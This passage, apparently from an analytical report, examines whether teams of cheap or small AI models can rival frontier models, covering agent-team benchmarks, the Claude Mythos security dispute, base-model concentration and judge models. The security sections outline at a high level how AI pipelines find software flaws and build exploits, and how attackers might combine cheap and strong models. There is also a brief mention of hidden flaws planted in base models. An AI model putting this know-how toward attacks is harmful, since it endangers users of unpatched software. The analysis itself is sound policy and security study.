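| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Discussion |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Discussion |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

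Financial analysis gained most because agents could research regulatory filings, news and company data at the same time. In the game, one agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed its own agent, and then used its budget on messages. The independent teams did worst, at 17%.

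Every team design did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent at repairing real software. The researchers tested only 20 problems per combination, so small differences in these results mean little.

Whether a team helped depended most on how well a single agent already did. When a single agent's accuracy was above about 45%, adding agents usually brought no gain. In 94% of the validation cases in the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help. The paper calls it a practical rule, not a universal principle, and office tasks are an exception in the table above. The Minecraft result could have two causes, because the task is sequential and a single agent was already above the threshold.

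If the rule holds more widely, working in a team would help a small model more than a frontier model on the same task, because the small model scores lower alone. Teams would then bring small developers closer to the frontier on that task. But frontier models also score below 45% on harder tasks, so laboratories could use teams to reach new capabilities earlier.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single model working alone with five team designs, including debate, a planner with workers, and a judge choosing among independent answers. The single model and the teams had the same budget of thinking tokens. The questions required linking several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then a fact about that town. The experiments used four models, ranging from Qwen3-30B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

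With a budget of 100 tokens, too small for useful reasoning, the debate team averaged 37% and the single model 29%. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39% and the debate team 38%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model scored highest or statistically tied for the highest score.

They explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single model can see, and *M* the messages that a team passes on after reading *C*. Then

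I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing tells us about another. Messages can lose information from the original text but can't add any, so an ideal reader of the full text does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

Unlike the theorem's ideal reader, real models miss facts in long or cluttered documents, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single models in those cases. A specialist may also pick up information in the text that the general model misses. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt teams of copies that all read the same short text, but a weaker reason to doubt teams of real specialists.

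*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) gives good evidence that the benefit of combining models can come from more than extra computation. Its teams learned how to organize themselves from only 15 mathematics problems and 25 graduate-level questions. On new problems, team members could challenge and repair one another's reasoning. The teams averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, while their strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% with as much computation as the team.

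More computation therefore accounts for about 10 of the 18 points gained, and teamwork for about 8. A perfect router choosing among the members' separate answers scored 59.0%. The team scored higher, so it must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. This kind of gain could let a group reach a capability first.

These results are compatible with Tran and Kiela's. Across eight benchmarks, the learned teams gained most where members could distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect. This is often possible for a step in a proof, but harder for an obscure fact about a town.

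### Speed and the cost of coordination

A team may also finish sooner without being any more capable. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) measured this with teams of one to five copies of the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library.

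They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If a fraction *p* of the work can happen at the same time, *s* workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel, five agents could be up to 3.6 times as fast as one. If only 50% can, they could be at most 1.7 times as fast, and no number of agents could double the speed.

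The teams usually fell short of these limits. On the most parallel tasks, the typical speedup was 2.19 times. Across all tasks, teams with jobs assigned in advance were a median of 1.36 times as fast as one agent, but teams that divided the work themselves were slower than one agent, at a median of 0.88 times its speed. Their members overwrote one another's files or started a function before the code it relied on existed. They had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs.

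Agents in self-organized teams spent less time waiting for a slow teammate because another agent could take over its work. But on mostly sequential tasks, even teams with assigned jobs used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens to finish 1.13 times as fast.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle to work as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

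A market in which hundreds of independent models find one another and divide the work themselves therefore looks inefficient at present. A capable system is more likely to have a deliberate design and a coordinator. Regulators would then have somebody to question, but one skilled group could also publish a good design for everybody else to copy. Mieczkowski and colleagues didn't test teams of different models, and they fixed in advance which subtasks depended on which, so their results may not carry over to open-ended work.

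### Small specialists as parts

Most of these team experiments used general models, several of them large. Researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University tested small specialists more directly by training Qwen3 models to choose software tools for an AI agent (summarized in Moore, 2026, *Journal Club*). The model breaks a request into separate jobs, a search system finds possible tools for each job, and the model chooses among them.

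The trained 8-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right set of tools 41.5% of the time, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version did so 37.6% of the time. Llama-4-Maverick, a general model with 402 billion parameters, reached 30.6% with the best instructions the researchers tried. The small models also kept some of their skill on collections of tools they had not seen in training.

This is clear evidence that training can make up for a large difference in size on a narrow job. But Llama-4-Maverick was well behind the best models of 2026 and had no special training for the task, so the result doesn't show that small models beat the frontier. Even the best specialist failed to choose the full set of tools correctly more than half the time, and a wrong choice can ruin everything that follows. The researchers did not test whether the agent then used the tools successfully.

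*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) tests a whole system on banking tasks. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's usual mistakes, and in one version sent difficult situations to a larger model. He then measured success and total inference cost (the cost of running the trained models) at three budget levels, using tasks not used in development.

The 7% figure excludes the developers' time. If a frontier model costs $1 per job and the cheaper system costs 7 cents, $10,000 of extra development pays for itself after about 10,750 jobs. A large bank could easily reach that volume, but a firm with a few hundred unusual cases would struggle to. The method also needs a way to tell which runs succeeded, so it depends on a judge, as repeated attempts do. The version that escalates still needs the larger model for the hardest situations, so its success doesn't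 mean that small models could have managed alone.

### Do combinations always win?

AI researcher Andrew Trask claimed in June 2026 that combinations of models will always beat single models. He drew on a test by OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Thomas describes the test in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. In OpenRouter's Fusion product, several models research a question separately, a judge compares their reports, and a model writes the final answer.

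OpenRouter tested combinations of models on 100 difficult research tasks from the DRACO benchmark, each with about 39 grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every combination below.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 combined | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 combined | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 combined with itself | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro combined | 64.7% |
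| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |

The low-cost group in the fifth row came within a point of Fable 5 at half the cost. This result most favors a market of cheaper models, but two of the group's models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are large open-weight models rather than small ones. The group also relied on Opus 4.8, a frontier lab's model, to write its answers. OpenRouter did not test the same group with a small model in that role.

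Running Opus 4.8 twice achieved about three quarters of the gain from combining it with GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% alone, 65.5% when OpenRouter combined it with itself, and 67.6% when OpenRouter combined it with GPT-5.5.

Groups had a larger search budget than single models because each member had its own allowance of web searches. Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher alone with a larger allowance. Fable 5's safety filters also blocked seven tasks, so its scores cover only 93. OpenRouter warns that DRACO has no long tasks, which OpenRouter considers Fable's strength. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) repeats the OpenRouter scores as outside evidence for combining models, so it doesn't count as a second test.

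Teams of agents do not always outperform a single agent with the same budget. In the Minecraft game tested by Kim, Gu and colleagues, every team design did worse than one agent. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, teams had no advantage once the token budget was large enough for any reasoning.

Trask's claim is much easier to defend if the budget is unlimited. Anyone can add the best single model to a group and ignore the other members whenever they don't help, so a well-designed group never has to do worse than that model. But then the strongest combination will usually include the strongest model, as in OpenRouter's own table, where the best score came from a group that included Fable 5. Read this way, the claim doesn't imply that small developers have any particular advantage over the frontier laboratories.

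*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for a frontier laboratory's model. The researchers gave 23 of the hardest problems in a research-mathematics benchmark to agents that all ran GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents working independently solved 8 of the problems, and a team of four solved 13. A more elaborate organization, which deliberately looked for different approaches and had a team check each promising answer, solved 18.

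The sample is small, but an increase from 8 to 18 is too large to dismiss as luck. The researchers found that a simple group tends to settle on one approach and stay there, so the new design is largely meant to make copies of one model try different approaches. In a separate test, ProgramLab, they arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and choosing it raised scores by up to 13 points.

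A laboratory with the strongest model can get considerably better performance by organizing copies of it, and it can afford to run more copies than a small developer can. Small developers can use the same published methods on weaker models. On tasks where answers can be checked reliably, these methods could help small developers match last year's best models sooner and help the laboratories reach new capabilities earlier.

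## A field test: small open models and Claude Mythos in finding software flaws

A program can often check whether a suspected software flaw is real, so cheap models working together should do well in security. A dispute in April 2026 tested this. Anthropic had decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Within days, the security company AISLE reported that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work.

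### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted software owners to fix flaws first. It therefore gave access to Mythos to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software.

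Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June these partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking with it. The partners had exclusive access to this class of model for nine weeks, although the version with fewer safeguards stayed restricted.

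Finding a flaw is a different skill from building an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. Many flaws never lead to an exploit because other protections block the attack. Anthropic was most worried about exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Mythos with Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to build exploits, and the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

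Mythos also ran inside a system that organized its search. The researchers first had the model rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Many copies then searched different files, running the program to test suspected flaws, and a final copy checked the reports. About a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The dispute was therefore about how much of this work a cheaper model could do inside a similar system.

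### Eight cheaper models and two known flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes testing eight models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. These were the OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an attacker take complete control of some servers. Fort gave the models the function that contained each flaw and asked them to assess it.

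All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, but only GPT-OSS-120b fully recovered the reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, so Fort tested most of the models on that code too.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognized the repaired code as safe | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
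| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

The results in the third column make those in the second much less impressive, because a model that flags both the broken and the repaired version as dangerous may have learned only that code in a security test usually has a flaw. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to get both versions right every time.

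Fort also made the search much easier than it would be in practice. He told the models where the data came from, and for the OpenBSD flaw he suggested which behavior to consider. He acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what these models would do in a fully independent search. But he argues that a good system narrows the search before a model sees the code, as Anthropic's did when it ranked the files.

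The eight models vary a lot in size. GPT-OSS-20b, which cost 11 cents per million tokens, uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion in total. The most successful, GPT-OSS-120b, is an open-weight model from OpenAI, so even the best result for cheap models depended on a frontier laboratory.

AISLE sells a system for finding and repairing flaws, and Fort's conclusion that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model" is also a reason to buy it. Anthropic has a similar interest in presenting Mythos as exceptional. However, Fort published his prompts and the models' full answers, which let other companies see how much help he had given the models.

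### Searching without hints

*Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test, which the code-scanning company Semgrep ran ten days after the Mythos announcement. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each of the two flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were leading closed models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus represented open models. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and none gave a fully correct account of either.

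The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the function containing the flaw. On FreeBSD, all three closed models identified the flaw every time, and Qwen did so in seven of eight attempts. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 and Qwen each fully explained the flaw once in eight attempts, and Gemini missed it every time.

These results partly support Fort, although Semgrep took them as evidence against AISLE's claims. The closed models failed on whole files too, so the test shows how much a narrower search helps every model, but little about the difference between cheap and expensive ones. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos, so nobody knows how it would have done with the same prompt. Eight attempts are few for a cheap model, since someone running a real search could afford hundreds, provided they had a way to pick out the right answer.

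AISLE addressed the complaint about hints in its next test. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that reads every file in a program. A model writes a security briefing on each file, looks for flaws, then reviews its findings over several rounds, searching the rest of the program for related code. The default model was GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest and cheapest in OpenAI's range at the time.

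With the scanner's help, four of six models found the FreeBSD flaw in two or three of three runs on the original file... 

A fifth model, the full-sized GPT-5.4, found it every time, and Qwen3 32B found it once. The review rounds also removed most of the false alarms. On the repaired file, only Qwen3 32B still reported the flaw, in one run of three. Fort gives no such result for the harder OpenBSD flaw, and he expects the scanner to miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's commercial system has found.

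He then ran the scanner on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort's team took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and examined them with coding assistants. Several were real, including one memory error about 26 years old, though its severity was still uncertain when he wrote. The scans and tests cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the team's time.

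An invented example shows why so many findings need review. Suppose 20 of the 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a scanner catches 16 of them but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other files. It reports about 366 files, and about one report in 23 is correct. If a second check removes 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real flaws, about 49 reports remain, and about 14 of them are correct. A team can review that many in a few days.

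In *System Over Model, Tested*, a researcher who writes as clearbluejar reran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw, using two open-weight models that each fit on one consumer graphics card. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. In repeated runs on the file that contained it, Gemma 4 31B found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 tries. False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first scan produced 30 findings, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to the known flaw.

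An additional check for whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 findings to 5. In a separate test, it kept the known flaw all five times. This is good evidence that a better system can make up for a weak model, though clearbluejar already knew the right answer when designing the check. All the work cost about $12.

Small models have more trouble when a system has to run programs and decide what to try next. Niels Provos, who added the flawed OpenBSD code in 1998, built an open-source system for this kind of investigation. He reports in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that it found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model running on its developer's hardware. A smaller distilled model couldn't run the process. Provos also used Opus 4.7, a stronger closed model, to work out how serious the flaw was.

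### Results from curl, Firefox and other programs

Searching real programs for unknown flaws is a fairer test than finding known ones, because nobody can give hints about a flaw that nobody has found. One of the most closely watched cases was curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a Mythos scan of its 176,000 lines of code. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he added that it might do better on other programs.

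AISLE's commercial system later found more. Curl's June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, and AISLE received credit for six. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI security tool could find nothing further. AISLE then sent him 29 reports, and within days his team confirmed six more vulnerabilities, all of low severity, as Fort (2026) describes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

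Mozilla's results with Firefox gave the opposite impression. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. The April total was higher than that of the previous 15 months combined, according to the subtitle of *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox With Claude Mythos Preview* (Grinstead et al., 2026).

The table adds tallies for FreeBSD and for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*.

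| Program and period | Mythos or Anthropic | AISLE |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, April | 271 of 423 fixes | No comparable figure |
| OpenSSL, April release | 1 flaw, also reported by AISLE | 5 flaws |
| FreeBSD, March and April | 3 flaws | 3 flaws |
| curl, May and June | 1 flaw in the May scan | 6 flaws in the June release |
| curl, late August | None in the latest scan | 6 flaws |

These figures are not a controlled comparison, because each search removes flaws that the next could have found. If two equally good tools each find half of the remaining flaws in a program that starts with 20, the first finds 10 and the second finds 5. By May, other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, so Mythos had fewer easy flaws left to find. AISLE's later results are more impressive because its system searched after Mythos had finished.

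The searchers also had different amounts of experience with each program. AISLE had been examining curl since 2025, and curl's developers already used AISLE's product. An outside person ran the May scan with Mythos and sent Stenberg the report. Firefox is much larger and more complicated than curl, so it probably had more flaws left to find. Public credits also leave out unpatched flaws, and over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it.

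AISLE's results aren't much evidence about small models either. Fort writes that AISLE has used many models, including Anthropic's, but he doesn't name the ones that found the curl flaws. The six-to-zero result in August is good evidence that a specialist company's system can beat a frontier laboratory's at finding certain flaws, but a system built only from small models might not have done the same. In November 2026, Cohere, which develops its own large language models, announced that it had bought AISLE.

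### Later tests

Semgrep ran a more systematic test in August, when Mythos became available through Anthropic's security product. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers one kind of flaw, in which a program lets a user access someone else's data because it fails to check permission. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four programs. Mythos found 20 of them, which placed it 15th of 17 configurations.

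| Model | Share of real flaws found | Share of its reports that were correct | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.4% | 83.3% | $2.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.8% | 76.5% | $8.62 |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | Not known |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

Two open-weight models found more of these flaws than Mythos, but closed models from frontier laboratories got the best results. DeepSeek V4 Flash, by far the cheapest in the table, was usually right when it reported a flaw, but it found only one flaw in fifteen.

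The low score for Mythos may be due more to the product around it than to the model itself. Anthropic had set up that product to look for many kinds of flaw, while the other models looked for this one kind, and Semgrep scored the Mythos reports by a different method. The surrounding software can greatly affect how many flaws a model finds. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many with the best of three setups as with the worst. Semgrep sells such a setup, so it benefits from this finding, but the result fits the earlier experiments on combining models.

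Frontier models may also be better at choosing how to investigate. In July, the security firm Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find flaws in zlib, a compression library that experts have reviewed for years. According to the firm's *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), the model judged that rereading the code would be a poor use of effort, so it built tools to test the running program instead. Earlier models with the same goal tended to read the code and report whatever looked suspicious. AISLE's simple scanner can't change its approach because its designers fixed the steps in advance.

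### From a flaw to a working attack

The evidence favors Mythos much more clearly on building exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos's results on two new academic benchmarks. One uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos built an exploit that took full control of the engine for 21 of them. No other model did so with the same supporting software, though one other model did so twice with a private setup. The other benchmark has 898 flaws from a wider range of programs. Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

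Anthropic employs these researchers and ran the Claude models, but outside academics designed both benchmarks. The designers of the first also checked its results and records. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Fort's experiments provide little evidence against this. He asked the cheaper models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and many of the answers were plausible, but neither he nor the models tried to build the attack. He says AISLE doesn't claim to match Mythos at writing exploits. He argues that defenders rarely need to, since repairing a flaw stops every attack that depends on it.

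That is true only for people who install the repair. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits for 8 of the flaws without human help. Cheap models that find flaws might therefore do little to protect a hospital that takes months to update its equipment, and each published repair could make the hospital's old software easier to attack.

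### Which steps small models could do

The work divides into several steps, and the gap between small models and the frontier varies from one to the next.

| Step | Results for small or cheap models |
|---|---|
| Spotting a simple flaw in selected code | Worked even with 3.6 billion active parameters |
| Spotting a subtle flaw in selected code | One of eight models succeeded fully, with a hint |
| Searching a large program | Worked for some flaws when a system read every file |
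| Removing false alarms | Needed repeated review, extra checks and often people or stronger models |
| Running a long investigation with tools | A large open-weight model succeeded where a smaller one failed |
| Building a working exploit | No test showed small models near Mythos |

If a dangerous capability means finding flaws in thousands of programs and writing a working attack for each, small models did part of that work in these tests. They can supply many candidate flaws at very low cost. An attacker who also has human expertise, or access to one strong model, could use small models for the search and turn to the expert or the strong model only for the last step. Denying that attacker the strong model would help, but a skilled person could still do that step.

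An attacker can also accept a success rate that a researcher would call a failure, because an unreliable model may succeed after repeated attempts and the attacker can test every exploit privately. Opus 4.6 succeeded at this step twice in several hundred attempts, which suggests that a very unreliable model can still occasionally succeed. But Opus 4.6 was a frontier model, so the same may not be true of small models.

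Exploit-building seems to be a threshold harm, since an attack that works against unpatched software remains harmful after better models appear. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight models at that level would probably be too large for a hobbyist's computer, but a criminal group could rent the hardware to run them.

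## Where small models get their base models, judges and training data

OpenAI made GPT-OSS-120b, the cheap model that did best in AISLE's first test. A small-model market could have thousands of sellers and still depend on a few companies for its base models, training data, judges and chips. How widely such a market would spread power depends on whether the sellers could replace those suppliers.

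### One specialist and its suppliers

A university group built VulnLLM-R, its code-review specialist, on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it could have chosen a Llama model from Meta or a Gemma model from Google. Switching later would have meant training and testing again, because what a developer adds to one base model doesn't carry over to another. A LoRA adapter, for example, adjusts the weights of one particular model and is useless with any other.

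The training examples came from two open-weight models and from OpenAI's closed model o3, which supplied examples of tool use. Nobody can take an open-weight model back from people who already have a copy, but OpenAI could have closed the group's account. The group would then have had to find another model to produce the tool-use examples.

The group also had to decide which examples to keep. Its dataset included the right answers, so a program could make the choice. A firm that trains a model to write letters to hospital patients has no answer key, so it must pay people to grade the letters or use a judge model. It will also find it harder to prove that its product works. A security specialist can point to flaws that software maintainers have confirmed, but the letter-writing firm probably needs a good score from an evaluator that customers trust.

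A 7-billion-parameter model runs on a consumer graphics card, so its owner doesn't need a cloud company. Owners of larger models usually need a host, and the license affects whether they can switch to another one. DeepSeek releases the weights of its V4 models under the MIT license, which lets anyone run, change or sell them, so a customer with the weights can move between hosts. DeepSeek's terms of service govern access through its own servers.

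| What a specialist needs | Typical suppliers | How easily its developer could switch |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Alibaba, Meta, Google, DeepSeek | Possible, but the developer must retrain and retest |
| Training examples | Stronger models, or people | Easy with open-weight models, but owners of closed models can refuse |
| Rewards | Test programs, answer keys, judge models | Easy where a program can check the answer |
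| Evaluation | Laboratories and independent ranking services | Easy, but a different judge may produce a different ranking |
| Hosting | Cloud companies, or the owner's computer | Easy for a small open-weight model |
| Chips | One dominant designer and a few manufacturers | Very hard |

### Which base models specialists come from

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). Of these, 441,895 were labeled "text generation". These numbers greatly overstate the variety on offer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes an IBM model with 146 descendants. Developers made 18 of these directly from IBM's model, and 13 of the 18 were just compressed copies. Many other models have almost no users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than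 half of the models then on the site had reached 200 downloads.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked which base models developers were adapting. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's Llama led in August 2024 with 44%. Alibaba's Qwen reached 69% in February 2026, when Llama had fallen to 11%.

The leading supplier changed twice in 26 months, so developers can evidently switch suppliers when they start a new model. But they tend to switch together, and at any time a large part of the market depends on one company.

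The 69% may be unusually high, because Alibaba released a new generation of Qwen that month. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Qwen's share was at least 40%. Lambert and Brand relied on the parent model that each upload listed, and they left out compressed copies and models with five downloads or fewer. Models that companies adapt and keep private don't appear in the data.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen had the largest share of that group. But large companies make these small models, and the strongest open models are themselves large. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens. Even the "Flash" version has 284 billion parameters. A small developer can adapt models like these but could not afford to train one.

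Open-weight licenses let developers keep using the models they already have, but don't require a supplier to release its next one. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, existing specialist models built on Qwen would keep working, but their developers wouldn't get the next base model and their products would slowly fall behind.

Models derived from the same base can also fail in the same way, because they can inherit its gaps or a deliberately planted hidden flaw. Suppose a buyer wants three independent judges and picks three at random from the derivatives of February 2026. There is a 33% chance that all three descend from Qwen (0.69³) and a 77% chance that at least two do. Even if the judges come from three different companies, most of them may share an origin.

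Checking for this has become harder. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *Spanner* describes a way to estimate, from weights alone, how closely two models are related. This could help a buyer check an open-weight specialist model whose seller had not named the base model, but not a closed model.

### Concentration from models to chips

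Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the concentration of each layer of the supply chain, using figures as of July 2026. The comparison uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which regulators use to judge mergers:

Index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each *s* is one supplier's share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

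| Layer | What the index measures | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Frontier models produced in 2025, by organization | About 490 | 20 |
| Developers | Use of models on OpenRouter | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Countries | Frontier models produced in 2026, by developer's country | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Cloud | Infrastructure services | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip design software | Market share | 2,030 | 5 |
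| High-bandwidth memory | Market share | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Market share | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Chip-printing machines | Most advanced type | About 10,000 | 1 |

Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI chips themselves, but one company supplies about 86% of them, and that share alone would add nearly 7,400 points to the index.

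Base-model ancestry would also score high on concentration. The new derivatives of February 2026 score about 4,900, counting only Qwen's 69% and Llama's 11%. With Qwen at 40% and Llama and Gemma at 10% each, the score is 1,800. The market for specialists could therefore look competitive to a customer even if the supply of base models behind it is highly concentrated.

The low scores for developers need more caution than the high scores for chips. The figure of 490 gives every frontier model the same weight, however many people use it. The figure of 1,150 comes from one routing service on a single day and leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter data because its range of models and users is limited and it favors models that are hard to get elsewhere. The country figure for 2026 covers only 23 models. The cloud figure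 is based on revenue from all kinds of computing, including AI.

Akimitsu also distinguishes two ways a concentrated supplier can hurt its customers, by raising its price or by cutting off supply. A price rise matters in proportion to the input's share of total cost. If hosting makes up half of a specialist firm's costs, a 10% increase in the price of hosting raises the firm's total costs by 5%. For the most concentrated inputs, the main danger is losing the supply. The metal gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so its price hardly matters, but China produces about 99% of it and can refuse to export it.

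A market of small models would spread sales among more developers without changing the layers they depend on, such as chip supply. Governments benefit from the concentration of chip supply because they can slow frontier training by restricting a few suppliers. These restrictions affect small models much less, since a 7-billion-parameter model can run on hardware that millions of people already own.

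### What a judge controls

Replacing a judge costs much less than replacing a chip supplier, but a judge can more directly influence which specialist models succeed. Its scores determine which models a router sends customers to and which behavior a developer rewards in training.

The effect of these scores depends heavily on how the router uses them. Suppose two specialists are equally good, but the judge's bias gives one 80.5 points and the other 80. A router that always picks the higher score sends the first specialist every request, while one that divides requests in proportion to the scores sends it 50.2%. In the first case, a difference too small for any customer to notice can put a company out of business. Its competitors will also learn what the judge scores highly and train their next models to produce it.

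Judges have also become more important in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. Many of these techniques need something to score the model's attempts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes how one leading developer grades its models' answers during training. Where a program can check an answer, DeepSeek uses tests or simple rules. For other tasks, it writes grading criteria and has the model being trained apply them, so the model learns to judge and answer together. DeepSeek reports that this method needs very few human grades and gives robust scores. It also costs little and frees DeepSeek from relying on an outside judge. But a model that gets an answer wrong may make the same mistake when judging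 it, and so reward the wrong answer. Small developers who build on the finished model would inherit such errors.

### Do judges favor related models?

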